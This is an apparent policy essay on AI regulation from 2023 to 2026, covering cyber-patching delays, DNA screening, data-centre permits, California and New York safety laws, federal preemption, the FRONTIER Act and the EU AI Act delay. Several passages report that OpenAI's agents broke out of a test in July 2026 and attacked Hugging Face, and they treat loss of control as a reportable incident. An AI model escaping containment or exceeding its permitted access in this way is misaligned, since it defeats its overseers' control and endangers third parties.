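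The entrepreneur Steve Blank had already explained in *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) why those places worry him. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes, he predicted that the best-defended organisations would protect themselves while many others left their systems unrepaired for years. If defenders got such a model four months before criminals did, a software company that closed half of its remaining holes every month would have 6 percent left when the criminals got it, while a hospital that closed half every two years would have 89 percent. With a full year's head start, the hospital would still have 71 percent.

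A delay therefore does little for the hospital unless somebody pays for the repairs, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. But without the delay, the software company would have faced the criminals before it had fixed any of its security holes. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short restrictions can help in this way, so they disagree with moderate safety advocates less than the word "reject" suggests.

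Biological attacks are harder to defend against because human bodies can't be patched like software. Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene after a criminal has obtained advice from an AI, by tracking dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures are sensible and would also work against attackers who never used AI. But compulsory screening restricts DNA manufacturers who have harmed nobody in order to prevent an attack that hasn't happened, so it has two of the three features that make an intervention extraordinary. If screening is still worthwhile because it is cheap and the danger is grave, a cheap safety test for AI models could be worthwhile for the same reason.

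Resilience also needs agencies to share warnings, pay for repairs and help thousands of local bodies that have no security experts. Cowen wants this kind of government, but the Mises Institute thinks it's impossible. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that Washington isn't known for doing such work well, and think this is why bans look attractive.

After OpenAI's agents escaped in July, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published that autumn in AI as Normal Technology, revised parts of that view. It says the view gave too little weight to dangers during development and testing, relied too much on companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cyberattacks. It now calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do and for more investment in methods of controlling agents from outside.

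They also claim a success, since the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm. Hugging Face's defences contained the attack, which favours resilience. But the admission about testing is more damaging than it first appears. The 2025 paper argued that a badly behaved system would fail in less important settings long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. In July the agents broke out of a test, which was one of those less important settings.

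### Permits and power for data centres

Advanced AI needs data centres, which are huge buildings full of chips, and *Abundance*'s complaint about permits applies to them as much as to railways. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 American homes use. But cities and counties control most zoning, and states regulate the companies that sell electricity. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

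Some of the neighbours' complaints concern obvious externalities. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines before it had an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. The effect on other customers' electricity bills is less visible. If a utility builds a $1 billion power line meant to last 20 years and the data centre closes after five, the utility's other customers may have to pay the remaining $750 million.

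Ohio addressed this in 2025 by making new data centres served by one large utility pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000, which suggests that many developers had been reserving electricity they might never need. Techno-optimists have reason to like such a rule because it charges builders for the cost they impose without banning construction. It doesn't address residents' other concerns about noise and water.

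Large technology companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to pay for the power their data centres require. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to halt data centre construction. Basu (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI* that Buterin opposed a halt and preferred an emergency cut in computing power. Congress did not adopt a national halt, so in late 2026 local councils and state utility regulators still made most of the decisions. Data centres had also become an issue in that year's elections.

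Joining local opponents of data centers would give safety advocates only a crude way to limit AI. If Ohio refuses a permit, the developer may build in Texas or abroad instead, and existing chips will keep running. Buterin's switch could stop a dangerous training run in any country that had installed it, but it wouldn't help families whose electricity bills have gone up.

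## How have these arguments fared in AI law since 2023?

While local councils decided where data centres could go, state and federal politicians argued over what AI developers owe the public. In October 2023, President Biden imposed the first federal requirement, ordering developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Congress had passed no comparable law, so the main disputes since then have been over state laws and whether the federal government should override them.

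### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Investors, including Andreessen's firm, argued that the bill would hurt start-ups and discourage open-weight models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, answered that it mostly required large companies to run tests they had already promised to run.

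Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly for a different reason. He wrote in his veto message that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also worried about innovation, but rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting. Taken at face value, his objection about size would justify rules covering more models, which is the opposite of what the investors wanted.

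Newsom's next decision suggests that the arguments about cost and liability persuaded him more than the one about small models. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, uses the same 10^26 threshold and spares smaller companies its main duties, but those duties are much lighter. Large developers must publish a safety plan and report critical incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. They don't have to hire an auditor or build an off switch, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation.

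### The ten-year ban and the executive order

Between those two decisions, in May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban from the bill.

The vote overstates opposition to the ban, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The compromise collapsed when Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support because she wanted to protect children's safety laws and her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. Safety advocates also opposed the ban, but fear of extinction had little effect on the vote.

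A second attempt, attached to that year's defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that federal law already displaces state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

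A president can sue a state or try to withhold money from it, but he can't repeal its laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this objection at each stage. The order could still influence states that had not yet passed a law, because legislators had to consider the money their states might lose.

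### Four states under pressure

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York still signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, later that December. She had negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

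In Utah, the administration stopped a bill by a fellow Republican, state representative Doug Fiefia. HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots would also have needed a plan for protecting children. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a state House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. HB 286 would have added little work for companies that already complied with SB 53, apart from the child-protection plan, so the burden on developers doesn't explain such strong opposition. The administration seems to have wanted to prevent any further state law.

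Colorado is the best example of a state retreating. Its 2024 act on AI decisions about jobs, loans and housing never took effect in its original form. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but the push for changes began before them. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act, and legislators had already postponed it after businesses complained that it was too expensive and too vague.

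The same arguments failed elsewhere. In Connecticut, the trade group CCIA asked the governor to veto a broad AI bill because it would add to a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast. In May, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which covers the safety of the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

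### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined safety duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws about how companies build models. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but argued that the ban on state laws made it worse than nothing. The sponsors narrowed the ban and introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

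The bill regulates developers in three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The table is based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | At least one model above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
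| Revenue over three years | Any | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Main duties | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit; report regularly on risks from internal use | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

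The yearly audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This is the kind of cost-benefit test Sunstein prefers, and it is far from the strong precautionary principle. But the verifier would need to know the probability of disaster, which none of the economists who modeled AI risk could measure, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

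Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would require each verifier to show that it is independent of the industry and to send its reports to the government and the company at the same time. It would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for bad work would be losing the licence.

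The bill covers what happens inside a laboratory, which a licence to sell would not. It counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical incident, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, which would have put the deadline at about 22 July. The story was public by 23 July, when one of the bill's sponsors mentioned it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The reporting duty would matter more for an incident with no outside victim to publicise it.

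The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. This comes close to the small law Ball wants, and it would have given Anthropic a clear way to appeal when the administration made it suspend its models in June.

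The tiers have two gaps. Like other revenue thresholds, they would exempt a start-up with no revenue, even if it had spent $2 billion. Officials may also raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law to cover a dangerous model built with fewer than 10^26 operations. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too.

### From a ceiling to a floor

As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary named the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as the bill's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

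While the bill waited in committee, the administration chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its promises include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from seven AI companies in July 2023. The accord is evidence that the companies can tolerate outside audits, which makes it harder for them to argue that a law requiring audits would be ruinous.

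On 19 November Trahan announced that she would turn the bill's preemption clause into a floor, so that the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. For example, the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 24 hours. A company operating nationwide would have to meet the strictest rule in each area, so a floor would guarantee a minimum of safety without creating a single standard. Courts would also have to decide which law protects people more when, for instance, a state sets a shorter deadline but requires no audits.

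According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. The House had not passed the bill by early December, and the bill will have to start again if it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027. According to Keith, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year when they spoke at a Washington event on 1 December.

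### Why opponents of central power want a national rule

Many people who distrust central planners asked Washington to overrule the states on AI, though they usually want decisions made close to the people affected. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants one set of national AI rules.

Their reason is that the United States is a single market. A developer sells much the same model in every state and can't easily train a different one for each, so the strictest large state effectively sets the rule for everybody. Texans then live under a law written by Californians they can't vote out. This is a respectable classical liberal argument. Hayek argued in *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (1939) that free trade within a federation would limit how far its member states could interfere in the economy. He added that some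 of the powers the states lost should not pass to the federal government either. The ten-year ban came close to that idea because it would have displaced state rules without putting federal ones in their place, which is also why calling it a "national standard" was misleading.

The case for a single rule is strongest where state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the December event that some laws require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the data they would need to do it. Frontier safety laws conflict much less, because New York copied much of California's. The original FRONTIER Act would therefore have overridden state laws where they were most alike, and left states free to regulate chatbots for children, where companies have better grounds to complain.

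Many Republicans outside Washington disagreed with the administration. On 16 June, 203 state legislators signed a letter against the three-year ban in the Great American AI Act. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 98 of them were Republicans. Fiefia, a signer who worked at Google before entering politics, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where different rules can be tried and Congress can find examples to build on, and says that "three years is a lifetime in AI". This is Hayek's argument for trial and error, applied to laws instead of products.

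Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, although HB 286 dealt largely with such risks. These positions are consistent if states should act only until Congress does. He beat a sitting state senator in June's Republican primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5, and plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027. California is less consistent than its defenders in Washington, because SB 53 overrides any new city or county rules on the same subject.

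### What the 2026 elections can show

Two networks of campaign groups spent heavily on the midterm elections. NDTV Profit reports that Public First, which wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided. The amounts are uncertain, because Molly White's tracker puts AI groups' spending at $79 million across 68 seats, less than the combined total for these two networks.

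The win rates, 59 percent against 85 percent, are weak evidence of what voters think of either side's case. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. If, hypothetically, 36 of its 48 candidates could hardly have lost, it won only 5 of the other 12 races. Some of its winners also don't share its views. Byron Donalds, whom it had supported with over $2 million in advertising, came out in favour of state AI rules and was elected governor of Florida.

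A national swing to the Democrats matters even more. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites a finding that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Candidates' parties apparently mattered more than who had paid for their advertisements.

The most expensive contest directly about an AI law was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result wasn't a vote against regulation. Other legislators may still have learned from the race that writing an AI law can attract a well-funded opponent.

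Polls are better evidence of what voters wanted, though still imprecise. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Someone worried about electricity bills could give that answer without having an opinion on safety audits.

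Opponents of regulation also need fewer votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, and Trump could veto whatever passed. But a law that overrides the states faces the same obstacles, so state laws will probably stay in force for now.

### Europe delays its broadest rules

The European Union passed a much broader law than any American state has. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus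 on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

European officials argued that companies couldn't prepare because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards, and that Europe was falling behind economically. The first argument is hard to dispute and fits Stern's findings on medical devices, since imposing duties before explaining them would have caused delay for little benefit. The second is more general and would support weakening almost any rule.

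The EU delayed the rules in its law that most resemble Colorado's original act, which were also the rules with the least settled requirements. It kept the duties of companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated child abuse images and on intimate images made without consent, both of which cause obvious harm.

### Which arguments changed laws

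The argument about burdens on small firms has had the most visible effect. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both reserve their heaviest duties for very large companies, and sponsors of the federal bill advertised how few developers it would cover. Complaints about vague and expensive duties helped persuade legislators to rewrite Colorado's law and delay Europe's, though published estimates of compliance costs are too weak to show that these changes were justified. The Colorado and European laws covered thousands of ordinary businesses, so they had many more opponents than a law covering only a few laboratories would have.

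The argument for a single national market has not yet persuaded Congress to override a state law. It seems to have had more influence in New York, where Hochul presented the state's match with California's rules as a common benchmark. The warning about China appeared in nearly every federal attempt at preemption, but California, New York and Illinois still passed safety laws.

Safety advocates have won requirements that developers disclose plans and report accidents. These requirements cost developers little and still let them release a model without permission. Safety advocates have not won prior approval or strict liability. New York dropped the provision closest to prior approval, its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would go further, but only if a catastrophe were imminent.

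Events may have influenced the federal government more than any of these arguments did. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The administration had spent months dismissing AI's dangers and trying to block state safety laws, but by June it had set up its own tests for frontier models.
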